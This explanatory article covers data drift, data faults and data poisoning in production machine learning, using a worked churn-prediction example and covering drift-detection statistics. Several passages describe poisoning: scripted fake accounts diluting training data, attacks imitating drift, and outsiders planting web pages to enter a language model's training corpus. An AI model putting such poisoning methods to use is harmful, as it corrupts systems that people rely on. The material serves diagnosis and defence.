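# Data drift, data poisoning and the cost of diagnosing failures in production machine learning

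## The production pipeline and the ways its data change

A machine learning model is a function, fitted by a computer to past examples, that returns a prediction for a new case. Banks use such models to flag fraud, shops use them to rank products, and subscription businesses use them to guess which customers are about to leave. A model is "in production" once an organisation relies on it for daily work. The data it receives may then stop resembling the data it learned from, because the world has changed, the software that prepares the data has broken, or someone has tampered with the data. *Data drift* is a change over time in the distribution of the data a deployed model receives, whatever the cause. *Data poisoning* is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to change what a model learns. Maintaining a model under these conditions is expensive. In *Hidden Technical Debt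 in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued that "massive ongoing maintenance costs" commonly follow the quick early wins.

The model is a small part of what needs maintaining. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and defined a machine learning system broadly to include the data sources, the code that transforms their data, the servers, the application that uses the predictions and the people who run the system. The *production pipeline*, the system's technical core, is the chain of data sources, transformations, training, model and serving software that turns live data into predictions.

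### One prediction, from source table to training set

A music-streaming service might want to predict churn, meaning which customers will leave. KKBOX, a streaming company in Asia, released three years of subscriber records for a competition on this problem in 2018. *Predicting Customer Churn* (Gregory, 2018) describes the entry that beat 574 other teams. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the task as a model that runs every day. A service built this way would work as follows.

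For example, the model scores a subscriber on 1 March, seven days before her plan expires on 8 March. Her data are in three source tables: a member table with her birth and registration dates, a transaction table with her payments and cancellations, and a log of her listening. Software joins the tables by matching their rows on her subscriber identifier. It adds up her listening events into a daily snapshot of plays and listening time over recent weeks, translates payment codes into payment types, converts currencies, and fills missing values with defaults (imputation).

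The result is a row of numbers, called *features*, which the model takes as input. Gregory tried 208 features and kept 76, testing each on a month of data that the model had not trained on. Typical features are the number of days since the last login, the number of past cancellations, and the change in listening from one period to the next. More than 80% of the 208 came from the listening log and the transactions, so a fault in either table can affect a large part of the input.

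The model in this case is a collection of small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features. It combines their outputs into a score between 0 and 1, say 0.31, and the marketing team may send her a discount on the strength of it. Then everyone waits. Churn here means failure to renew within 30 days after expiry, so the service cannot be sure that she has left until 7 April, 37 days after the score. That wait is the *label delay*, a "label" being the recorded outcome that goes with a row of features. Written as one line, the pipeline runs:

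source tables → joins → aggregation → features → model → score → (37 days) → outcome → next training set → next model

To build the next training set, the service pairs each outcome with the features as they were on the day of the score. It can save those features at the time or rebuild them later from the tables. If the tables have changed in between, rebuilding can train the new model on inputs that no live prediction used. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, Zinkevich recommends saving the features and reports that the quality of YouTube's home page improved significantly after it began doing so. Date calculations can introduce errors even when the tables don't change. In Gregory's example, a last login on 30 January gives "days since last login" a value of 1 for the January data and 29 for the February data. A script that counts from the wrong day in one of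 the two months turns a useful feature into noise.

The delay also limits how fresh the training data can be. A model retrained on 1 April can use complete outcomes only for scores up to about 23 February. Renewals come in sooner, but a training set built from early outcomes would include hardly any subscribers who left. If the subscriber stays because of the discount, she enters the data as a high-risk customer who renewed, and the next model learns from behaviour that the current model helped cause. Zinkevich counts such feedback loops among the causes of *training-serving skew*, a gap between a model's performance in training and in live use.

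### Three ways a distribution can change

Some notation makes the possible changes precise. Let X stand for the inputs and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the subscriber leaves. P(X) is the mix of inputs, for instance the share of subscribers who listen a lot. P(Y) is the overall share who leave. P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", is the share who leave among subscribers with particular inputs, and this is the quantity the churn model estimates. P(X|Y) runs the other way: among those who left, how common were particular inputs? The joint distribution, which describes inputs and outcomes together, splits up in either direction:

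P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The standard kinds of drift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays fixed. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 subscribers and a single input, whether each subscriber's listening is light or heavy.

| | Light listeners | of whom leave | Heavy listeners | of whom leave | All leavers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference month | 260 | 80 (31%) | 740 | 20 (3%) | 100 |
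| Covariate shift | 520 | 160 (31%) | 480 | 13 (3%) | 173 |
| Label shift | 320 | 160 (50%) | 680 | 40 (6%) | 200 |
| Concept drift | 260 | 26 (10%) | 740 | 20 (3%) | 46 |

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a deal with a phone company doubles the number of light listeners. Each group still leaves at its old rate, but total departures rise from 100 to 173.

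*Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a price rise doubles the share of listeners who leave from 10% to 20%, but light listeners still make up 80% of leavers and 20% of stayers. The probability that a light listener leaves then rises from 31% to 50%. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, but anyone who knows the new P(Y) can calculate the correction using Bayes' rule.

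*Concept drift* is any change in P(Y|X). Suppose the service adds podcasts, which its music log doesn't record. People who play little music now have another reason to stay, and only 26 of the 260 light listeners leave. The mix of inputs is unchanged, so a check on the inputs alone would not detect the drift.

Terminology varies between authors. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) follows common usage in data stream research and calls all of these changes "concept drift". The drift is "real" if P(Y|X) changes and "virtual" if only P(X) changes. The paper also classifies drift by speed. A price rise can switch the distribution overnight from an old one, D₀, to a new one, D₁. During a slow change of taste, the distribution is closer to a blend, (1 − α)D₀ + αD₁, in which α rises from 0 to 1. Old patterns may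 also return, as holiday listening does each year.

### True values and recorded values

The definitions so far assume that the tables record the true values. Leest and colleagues drop that assumption by borrowing a distinction from the statistics of measurement between the true value, X, and the recorded value, X*. The model receives only X*. If our subscriber played 40 songs last week, X is 40. If the join to the listening log works, X* is also 40, but if the join fails and the software fills the gap with a zero, X* is 0.

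Recorded data can therefore change because the true inputs and outcomes, P(X,Y), have changed, or because the pipeline has begun to record the same inputs differently, which is a change in P(X*|X). Recorded outcomes, Y*, can also differ from the true outcomes, Y, for example if the script that writes the churn labels has a bug. Leest and colleagues leave that case aside because a wrong label distorts only the measured performance of a model that is already running. But if a service retrains on its own labels, the errors also affect the next model.

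With X* in hand, three causes of trouble separate cleanly:

- *Population change* is drift that comes from the world being modelled. P(X,Y) itself moves.
- A *data fault* is an unintended error in collecting or transforming data, so that recorded values differ from true ones. Leest and colleagues group such faults into missing data (a failed join, an empty birth-date field), stale data (a listening snapshot that did not refresh) and inconsistent data (a payment code that now maps to a different payment type).
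- *Data poisoning* needs a person with a purpose. An attacker can forge records about real subscribers or create subscribers who do not exist, and the resulting statistics may resemble either a fault or a real change in the population.

These causes do not correspond one to one with covariate shift, label shift and concept drift. A failed join changes P(Y|X*), because the people with a recorded zero now include many active listeners who do not intend to leave. P(Y|X) stays the same, because nobody's behaviour has changed, but an engineer who looks only at the recorded data would call the change concept drift.

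### One symptom with three explanations

Suppose average recorded listening per subscriber drops by a fifth in a week.

Perhaps people are listening less. Light listeners leave more often, so in that case actual churn is about to rise and the model's higher scores are roughly right.

In an example from Leest and colleagues, a change in the format of subscriber identifiers breaks the join between subscribers and their listening events, and the software fills in zeros. The risk scores rise as they would if people had lost interest, but the true risk has not changed, and the marketing team sends discounts to people who were going to renew anyway.

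Another possible cause is that someone is feeding in false events. Suppose an outsider runs scripted accounts that play a few seconds of music a day and always renew. These accounts lower the average listening time, but genuine subscribers' scores stay correct at first. The harm comes when the accounts enter the training set as light listeners who stayed. If 540 of them are added to the 260 genuine light listeners in the reference month, the training data contain 80 leavers out of 800, or 10%. That is the same rate as in the concept-drift row of the table, where the change was real. A model trained on these data would badly underestimate the risk that a genuine light listener will leave.

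Korycki and Krawczyk focused on the confusion between real drift and injected imitations of it. They argued that the drift detectors of the time could not tell the two apart because they all assumed that drift comes from the data source itself. Delayed labels make the problem worse. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on models for decisions such as fraud screening, points out that poisoned data may enter a retraining batch before anyone detects them, and that the evidence of the damage is then in the labels the team would normally use to check the model.

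Streaming services certainly receive false listening events in bulk, which bears on how likely the attack is. The indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) describes a scheme that inflated streams on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music from about 2017 to 2024. Smith pleaded guilty on 19 March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*. The French service Deezer put fraud at 8% of all streams on its platform in 2025, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). For AI-generated tracks, Deezer (2026) put it at up to 85%. Both figures come from Deezer, which sells the detection technology.

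The bots in these cases were used to earn royalties, however, and they added listening, whereas the imagined attacker dilutes it. Nobody was trying to change what a model learned, so these cases are not poisoning in the strict sense. They do show that outsiders can add events to a service's listening log on a large scale, and a churn model trained on an unfiltered log would learn from those events whatever the motive.

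The explanation matters because each one calls for a different remedy. Engineers may need to retrain the model if listening has really changed, repair the join if it is broken, or remove scripted accounts from the training data. Retraining on the output of a broken join would teach the next model that zero listening is fairly safe. Leest and colleagues found by experiment that even an estimate of how much accuracy the model has lost can be wrong if it assumes the wrong explanation.

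### Silent failure

In all three cases the service keeps running. Zero is a valid number of songs, so the decision trees sort it like any other value, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, and the server delivers it on time. Ordinary software monitoring tracks things like response time, availability and error rates, which would all look normal. Naveed and colleagues call this a *silent failure*, in which the system stays up and returns technically valid responses while its predictions get worse. Imputation contributes to this because engineers add it to keep missing values from crashing the pipeline, and a crash would have revealed the failed join.

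Retraining can also hide a fault. Zinkevich writes that when a table that feeds a model stops updating, the system adjusts and its behaviour stays reasonably good while it slowly decays. One such table at Google Play had not been updated for six months, and refreshing it raised the app install rate by 2%.

Promptly checking scores against true outcomes would expose much of this, but the outcomes arrive late. In *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines*, Shankar and Parameswaran write that deployed models are hard to sustain because labels are not available in real time and any component can fail silently. If a join breaks at the streaming service on 1 March, the first complete set of outcomes arrives on 7 April, after the service has acted on more than five weeks of bad scores.

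### The same parts in a language-model system

A large language model is trained on a large amount of text to predict how text continues, and a system built on one has a similar pipeline. The web corpus, the collection of pages used for the original training, corresponds to the historical tables. Fine-tuning data, a smaller set of chosen examples used to adjust the trained model, corresponds to the labelled training set. Many systems also search a document store when a question arrives and pass the results to the model along with the question. These retrieved documents resemble the features that the streaming service looks up on the day of scoring. The model often runs on another company's servers, and that company may replace it with a new version, so the model can change without any action by the team that depends on it.

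The same causes also affect chatbots. Prices change and the help pages in the document store go out of date, an index fails to refresh, or an outsider plants pages on the open web so that they end up in the next training corpus. In each case, the chatbot still gives a fluent answer. Outcomes are scarcer than in the churn case because there is no set date when a chatbot's reply is recorded as a success or failure. Naveed and colleagues add that a team has to assess retrieval and generation separately, because a poor answer alone does not show whether the search missed the right document or the model misused it. Where the model also plans steps and operates other software, they advise monitoring the whole sequence of actions, since the final answer can be correct even when an earlier step was unsafe.

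## Why deployed models lose accuracy

A deployed model is a fixed function, so it always returns the same score for the same features. Its average error can still rise, either because it receives more cases of a kind it often gets wrong, or because it gets a familiar kind of case wrong more often than before. Simple algebra can separate the two effects.

### Splitting a rise in error

Let p(x) be the share of cases with input x, and r(x) the model's error rate on those cases. The average error is the sum of p(x)·r(x) over all inputs. With a subscript 0 for the reference period and 1 for the current one, the change in average error is

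Σ p₁(x) r₁(x) − Σ p₀(x) r₀(x)

Now add and subtract Σ p₁(x) r₀(x), the error the model would make if the mix of inputs had changed and nothing else had. The change becomes

Σ [p₁(x) − p₀(x)] r₀(x) + Σ p₁(x) [r₁(x) − r₀(x)]

The left-hand sum is the *mix effect*, the part due to the changed mix of inputs. The right-hand sum is the *rate effect*, the part due to changed error rates at each input. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia et al., 2025) starts from the same split. Pure covariate shift produces only a mix effect. Concept drift produces a rate effect, which can be positive or negative because a change in behaviour sometimes makes people easier to predict.

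Suppose the churn model is wrong about 30% of light listeners and 10% of heavy listeners. Light listeners then grow from 20% to 60% of subscribers, and the model's error on them rises to 40%. The average error for each combination of mix and error rates is:

| | Old error rates (30% and 10%) | New error rates (40% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix (20% light, 80% heavy) | 14% | 16% |
| New mix (60% light, 40% heavy) | 22% | 28% |

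The error doubled from 14% to 28%. If we change the mix first, as in the formula, the error rises to 22% and then to 28%, so the mix effect is 8 points and the rate effect is 6. If we change the mix last, the error rises to 16% and then to 28%, so the rate effect is 2 points and the mix effect is 12.

Both calculations are correct. They differ by 4 points, which is the extra 40% of subscribers who are now light listeners multiplied by the 10-point rise in light listeners' error rate, and which arises only because both changed. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) illustrates the problem with a cup of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. If each ingredient is credited with the pleasure it adds, whichever goes in last gets all the credit. One solution is to report the joint effect separately, which here gives 8 points for the mix, 2 for the error rates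 and 4 for the joint effect. Another is to average each change's contribution over the possible orders, as Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) do with Shapley values in *Why did the Model Fail?*.

The order can affect what a team decides to do. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) describes a procedure for credit-scoring models that tests first for a change in the mix of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining deterioration to decay of the model itself. In the churn example, that order would attribute 6 of the 14 points to the model, while the opposite order would attribute 2.

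The formula also assumes that every kind of case occurred in both periods. If a group of subscribers is new, r₀(x) has no value for them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) therefore compares error rates on a shared mix, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both periods. The paper's preferred weights are proportional to p₀(x)p₁(x) / [p₀(x) + p₁(x)], which makes light listeners 36% of the shared mix in our example. Moving from the old mix to the shared one adds 3.2 points of error, the change in error rates adds 3.6, and moving from the shared mix to the new one adds 7.2.

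Cai and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that predicts whether people have jobs. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland has more of the people whose employment was already hard to predict, the modeller can give such people more weight in the West Virginia data and refit the model. If similar people have different chances of employment in the two states, the modeller needs new labels from Maryland or additional features. If Maryland has groups that hardly appear in West Virginia, a survey of those groups would help most.

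The two effects can also cancel. If light listeners had shrunk to about 13% of subscribers while the error on them rose to 40%, the average would have stayed at 14%. Singh and colleagues designed their method to find sizeable subgroups whose predictions have become much worse, even when the average has barely moved.

### When the outcome becomes rarer

Label shift changes the mix of inputs and the error rates together, so it is easier to follow from the outcome's side. Suppose the churn model flags 80% of the subscribers who will leave (its *sensitivity*) and 5% of those who will stay (its *false-positive rate*). Under label shift, leavers still look like leavers and stayers like stayers. Since the model sees only their features, both rates stay the same when the share who leave falls from 10% to 2%. For 1,000 subscribers:

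| | 10% leave | 2% leave |
|---|---|---|
| Leavers | 100 | 20 |
| Leavers flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Stayers flagged | 45 | 49 |
| Precision (share of flags that are right) | 64% | 25% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that are right) | 93.5% | 94.7% |

In general, with sensitivity s, false-positive rate f and a share π who leave,

precision = sπ / [sπ + f(1 − π)]

As π, the share of customers who leave, falls, false alarms make up more of the flags. In the reference month, about one discount in three went to a customer who would have stayed anyway; now three in four do. Accuracy has still risen slightly, because the model is right about 95% of stayers but only 80% of leavers, and stayers now make up a larger share of customers. A model that flagged nobody would now be 98% accurate. Whether the model has got worse therefore depends on the measure. The marketing team, which pays for the discounts,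 would look at precision, the share of flagged customers who would actually have left.

### What data faults do to the features

So far the features have been recorded correctly. A data fault can change the error rate at a recorded input even when no subscriber has changed. The reference month in the previous section had 260 light listeners, of whom 80 left, and 740 heavy listeners, of whom 20 left. Suppose a join fails for a random half of subscribers and the software records zero listening for them. About 370 heavy listeners are now recorded as light, and about 10 of them will leave. The recorded light group grows to about 630 people, of whom about 90, or 14%, will leave, but the model still predicts that 31% will.

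Leest and colleagues group data faults as missing, stale or inconsistent data, and divide these groups into six common faults. The table also includes training-serving skew, which can occur when training and serving compute a feature differently.

| Fault | Example in the churn pipeline | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Missing field | More members leave their birth date blank | A default age, with the other features correct |
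| Failed join | Some members no longer match the profile table | Defaults for every feature from that table |
| Stale snapshot | The daily listening summary fails to refresh | Plausible totals from an earlier period |
| Lagging event stream | The software that counts live events falls behind | Totals without the latest events |
| Changed mapping | The list that translates payment codes changes | A new payment type for the same code |
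| Partly rolled-out workflow | Some servers run a new billing calculation | Two definitions of one feature side by side |
| Training-serving skew | The training script and the live service count plays differently | Values unlike those the model learned from |

When a field is missing or a join fails, many different people get the same default value. A failed join does more damage to the row because defaults replace every field from the joined table at once, such as age and country, and that combination of defaults may have been rare in training.

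The two freshness faults, stale snapshots and lagging streams, distort features differently. If a subscriber stops listening on 24 February and the service scores her on 1 March from a week-old snapshot, she still looks active. Across all subscribers, last week's totals look much like this week's, so the feature's distribution hardly changes even as its relationship to the outcome weakens. A lagging stream produces totals that are too low. If a feature counts events in the past hour and the software is 20 minutes behind, about a third of the events are missing when traffic is steady.

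Rolling out a new workflow in stages can look like gradual drift. If the old code records a payment as 9.99 and the new code records it as 999, the average payment climbs throughout the rollout and then levels off.

Unlike the other faults, training-serving skew can be present from the first day. For example, a model might be trained on each subscriber's plays for the whole day, because the training script runs weeks later, but score live subscribers at six in the morning using only that day's plays so far. Comparing this week's live features with last week's will never reveal the problem, because both weeks have it.

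Leest and colleagues injected all of these faults except skew into real datasets and compared a model's performance on the same rows with and without the fault. For the churn data they used the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity into one figure, here on a scale of 0 to 100. It moved by an average of 3.3 points when fields or joins failed, 1.7 points when the listening snapshot was one or two weeks out of date, and 1.6 points when mappings or workflows changed. Changed mappings and scales did far more harm in a model of trip durations, where R², the share of variation that the model explains, moved by 0.69 on average. The researchers chose how severe to make each fault, so these figures don't show which kind is worst in practice.

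The size of a fault is also a poor guide to its effect on the model. In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, Leest and colleagues found that a failed profile join in week 6 affected a substantial share of rows but reduced the model's performance only slightly, while a changed payment mapping in the same week reduced it the most. By week 12, refreshing the stale listening snapshot would have lowered the F1 score, because it would have reduced sensitivity more than it improved precision.

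### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can also cause its own drift when people act on its predictions and thereby change the outcomes it predicts, which is called *performative prediction*. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) lists economic cycles, new regulation and feedback from model-driven decisions among the reasons data change in lending, fraud detection and health care.

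When a service offers discounts to customers its churn model expects to leave, the discounts change the data used to retrain the model. Suppose half of a group of customers would leave without a discount, and the model gives them a score of 50%. The service sends a discount to everyone who scores above 40%, which persuades half of those who would have left to stay, so only 25% of the group leaves. The prediction was right about what would have happened without the discount, but the records make it look far too high. A model retrained on those records gives the group a score of 25%, which is below the threshold, so the service sends no discounts and half the group leaves. The next model returns to 50%, and the cycle repeats for as long as the service keeps retraining this way.

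Predictions can converge under a gentler policy. If the discount grows with the score, so that a score of s reduces the leaving rate to 0.5 × (1 − s), successive models predict 50%, 25%, 37.5% and 31%, and approach 33%, where the prediction matches the outcome it brings about. But this 33% applies to subscribers who receive discounts of a certain size, and would no longer be accurate if the marketing team changed its offer.

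Acting on a prediction can also help make it come true. When a lender charges borrowers more because its model rates them as risky, their repayments become harder to meet, and some default for that reason. Ordinary outcome data can't show which of them would have defaulted anyway. Similarly, a service that offers discounts to customers it expects to leave can learn how many would leave without them only by withholding discounts from a random group, losing some customers as a result.

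### A hosted model that changes under the application

When the provider of a hosted language model replaces it with a new version, the assumption above that the model stays fixed no longer holds. In the earlier notation, p(x) is unchanged, but r(x) may have changed for every x.

The streaming service might use a hosted model to sort complaints into "billing", "playback" and "other", with software that expects a one-word reply. An updated model might be better at classifying complaints but answer in full sentences, which the software would file under "other". That category would then jump without any change in the incoming complaints. Where a provider offers dated versions, the team can avoid sudden changes by staying on one until the provider withdraws it, but the model's knowledge will become increasingly outdated.

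### How quickly models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, carried out a broad early test of ageing. They combined four standard types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 pairs they simulated 20,000 deployments, each time training on the year of data before a random date t₀ and testing on data from dT days later. They measured ageing as a ratio of mean squared errors (MSE):

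E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

A ratio of 1 means that the model is as accurate as it was on the day of deployment. Errors grew with age in 91% of the model-dataset pairs. Some grew gradually, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose sharply. One neural network worked well for a year before it began to fail, on a dataset where a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. In other pairs, the typical error hardly changed but the spread widened, so bad predictions became more common even though the median error still looked reasonable.

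Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon, which drift can trigger but cannot entirely explain. The algebra above makes that hard to accept. The expected error of a fixed model depends only on the mix of inputs and the error rate at each input, and with correctly recorded data those can change only if P(X,Y) does. A safer reading is that harmful drift can be too subtle to see. The researchers had deliberately left out datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, but the changes that remained were still enough to make some models less accurate. The 91% figure also counts how often errors grew, but doesn't measure by how much. Eleven of the 32 datasets were share prices, which can rise above anything in a year of training data, and models built from decision trees cannot predict prices higher than those they were trained on.

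More recent work on tabular data also finds that the type of model matters. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) discusses tests that compare a random split of the data with a split by date, where models train on the past and predict the future. Retrieval-based models, which look up similar past rows before making a prediction, lost much of their advantage on the split by date, while plain neural networks were less affected. That makes sense if old rows go out of date first, but it also means that choosing a model by its results on a random split can lead to the wrong choice.

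The training method also affects how quickly a model loses accuracy. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tested clinical models at a different hospital system from the one where they were trained. After two years, a model trained on a single year of data had lost 11.5% of its performance, while the paper's own method, ADAPT, had lost 2.64%. A more conservative method called Maximin lost only 1.77% over eight years, but it was weak from the start and had the lowest worst-case accuracy. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) found a similar trade-off with photographs and text. The models that were most accurate on data from their own period declined fastest, because they relied on specific details that dated quickly. Large pretrained models with frozen internal settings declined more slowly but started out less accurate, so a slow decline is not enough reason to choose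 a model.

### Language models with old training data

A language model's knowledge stops at its *training cutoff*, the latest date in its training data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, isolated the effect of old text by training a separate small model on each year of three large web collections. They then tested every model on every year. If L(s,t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s (loss being a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text), the cost of the mismatch is

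ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

This loss grew steadily with the distance between the two years. It was larger when models had to predict later text than when they had to predict earlier text, and deployed models always have to handle later text. Part of the drift came from a change in how the text was collected. In 2017 Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage, and the number of websites in the collections doubled or tripled.

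*Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated monthly. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was about 30% higher than the updated model's. The paper also tested ways to prepare models for the future without new data, by averaging past versions or by continuing the direction in which their parameters had been moving. No method consistently beat using the latest version. However, the models had at most 770 million parameters, and a rise in perplexity doesn't translate directly into wrong answers.

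Changed facts do the clearest harm to an application. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a fact as drifted when its correct answer today differs from its correct answer at the model's cutoff, for example because an office has a new holder. This is a pure case of concept drift, because the right answer changes while the question stays the same. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a study of legal questions, cites medical tests in which eight major models did much worse on questions where newer evidence had overturned the verdict. The models often gave the old answer, which the older literature in their training data repeats many times.

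A language model's knowledge cutoff may be uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated events and found that their knowledge could end months or years away from the provider's stated cutoff. Some models had several partial cutoffs because different stages of training had added knowledge from different periods.

Scores on general tasks show a less consistent pattern. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. Scores were lower on later questions about which papers a scientific article cites, but higher on later questions about news. The news articles end in 2020, well before the cutoff of any 2026 model, so the rise must come from differences between periods rather than from the model ageing. *Test of Time* (2025) found no decline for eight leading models over 26 months, using questions that a language model had written from scientific papers.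 Others had reported a clear fall after the cutoff on a coding benchmark, but the fall disappeared when the problems were reworded without changing their solutions. At least some of the apparent ageing on such benchmarks therefore depends on how the questions are worded. A model could also keep its general skills while its facts go out of date, as when a support chatbot still understands customers but quotes last year's prices.

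### Drift that did no harm

Drift does not always reduce accuracy. If the churn model were wrong about 14% of light listeners and 14% of heavy listeners, a change in the proportions of the two groups would not affect its average error. Drift in a feature that the model barely uses also matters little. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a marketing campaign aimed at older shoppers, which temporarily lowers the share of page visits from younger ones. An alert on that feature would be statistically correct but would require no action.

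Vela and colleagues found that drift is sometimes harmless. Some of their models of hospital traffic and weather kept nearly the same error for several years, although patient numbers were falling and the weather data had large seasonal swings.

How much drift reduces accuracy can depend on the model. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) divided later card transactions from a fraud dataset into four consecutive periods and compared each with the training period. Between 54% and 70% of the features had drifted, according to a standard statistical test. Yet a Random Forest trained on labelled examples of fraud showed no statistically significant drop in its ability to rank fraudulent transactions above legitimate ones.

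However, an Isolation Forest, which flags unusual cases without using fraud labels, got clearly worse on the same transactions. Between the first and last periods, its F1 score fell from 0.27 to 0.20 and its average precision across all thresholds fell by 46%. Fraud became slightly rarer, falling from 4.32% to 3.75% of transactions, but by the precision formula above, that could account for a fall of at most 14%. A plausible explanation for the rest is that legitimate transactions had begun to look unusual compared with the training period, so the model ranked more of them above fraud.

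## Comparing new data with old

The streaming service waits 37 days to learn whether a churn score was right, and a lender can wait much longer. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses bank scorecards, which estimate a borrower's chance of default over a period such as the next 12 months. The bank can't compare predicted with actual defaults until that period ends. Until then, it can compare the people it scores now with those whose data it used to build the scorecard.

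Drift detection without outcomes usually follows these steps:

1. Choose *reference data*, which are labelled data from a period of known performance.
2. Choose a window of current data, such as the past day or week.
3. Compute a number that measures how much the two differ.
4. Raise an alert if the number exceeds a threshold.

The comparison does not use the labels in the reference data. The team needs those labels only to know that the model worked well in that period.

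### The population stability index

Banks most often use the *population stability index* (PSI). An analyst divides the reference values of a feature into bins and then finds the share of current records in each one. The statistics package in Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* usually makes ten bins, each with about 10% of the reference records. If q is a bin's share of the reference data and p is its share now, then

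PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

The two factors always have the same sign, so every bin that changes adds to the total. Suppose the streaming service sorts subscribers into four bins by weekly listening, each with 25% of subscribers in the reference month, and the shares are now 40, 30, 20 and 10%:

| Weekly listening | Reference share | Share now | p − q | ln(p / q) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
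| Lowest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Highest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Total | | | | | 0.228 |

By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs to be rebuilt. Our 0.23 therefore calls for investigation. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces these thresholds to a 1994 work by Lewis, who named the index and gave the thresholds in an example. They don't come from a calculation of their error rates. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, likewise objects that people use them without considering how often they raise false alarms or miss changes.

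The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the number of records. If nothing has changed, n records in B bins will produce an average PSI of about (B − 1)/n by chance, which is 0.18 for 50 records in ten bins. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets of that size from an unchanged population, and 23.6% of them reached 0.25. With 100 records, 0.9% did. They also simulated a real change with a true PSI of 0.1, and with 500 records in ten bins the measured PSI reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of cases. They count this as a failure to detect the change, which seems a little harsh because 0.1 is well below 0.25. It would be more useful to ask whether a change of 0.1 would harm the model.

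If a bin has records in only one of the two periods, the index is infinite. The formula that Potgieter and colleagues use avoids this by leaving out bins that are empty in the new data, but then a larger change can give a lower index. If the remaining heavy listeners in our example all moved to the lowest bin, the shares would be 50, 30, 20 and 0%, and the index would fall from 0.23 to 0.19. Adding a small count to every bin also keeps the index finite, but its value then depends on the count chosen.

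The PSI also ignores the order of the bins and any movement within a bin. It therefore suits unordered categories such as payment type, but for listening time, it treats a move to the next bin the same as a move from the highest bin to the lowest.

### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the order of the values and needs no bins. Let F(x) be the share of records with a value of x or less. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two periods:

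D = max |F_now(x) − F_ref(x)|

In our example, the cumulative shares were 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and are now 40, 70, 90 and 100%. The largest gap is 20 points, so D is at least 0.20. The test then calculates the *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution. A test "at the 5% level" raises an alarm when the p-value is below 5%, so it gives a false alarm in about 5% of comparisons where nothing has changed.

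Because D depends on how many records move, the test can miss a large error in a few of them. Suppose every subscriber pays 9.99 a month and a new billing system starts recording 1% of the payments as 999. The average recorded payment nearly doubles, but D is only 0.01, which the test would not detect with 1,000 records on each side. The test also needs values with a natural order. du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of the way a customer applied for credit (in a branch, online or by phone), where "largest gap" has no clear meaning.

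### Comparing many features at once

Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features relate to each other. Suppose that in both periods, half of subscribers are under 30 and half are heavy listeners. In the reference month, the heavy listeners were the under-30s, and now they are the over-30s. Neither feature's distribution has changed, so neither the PSI nor the KS test would detect the change.

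The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole rows. It uses a *kernel*, k, which is a function that scores how similar two rows are, and combines three averages:

MMD² = mean k(old, old) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(old, new)

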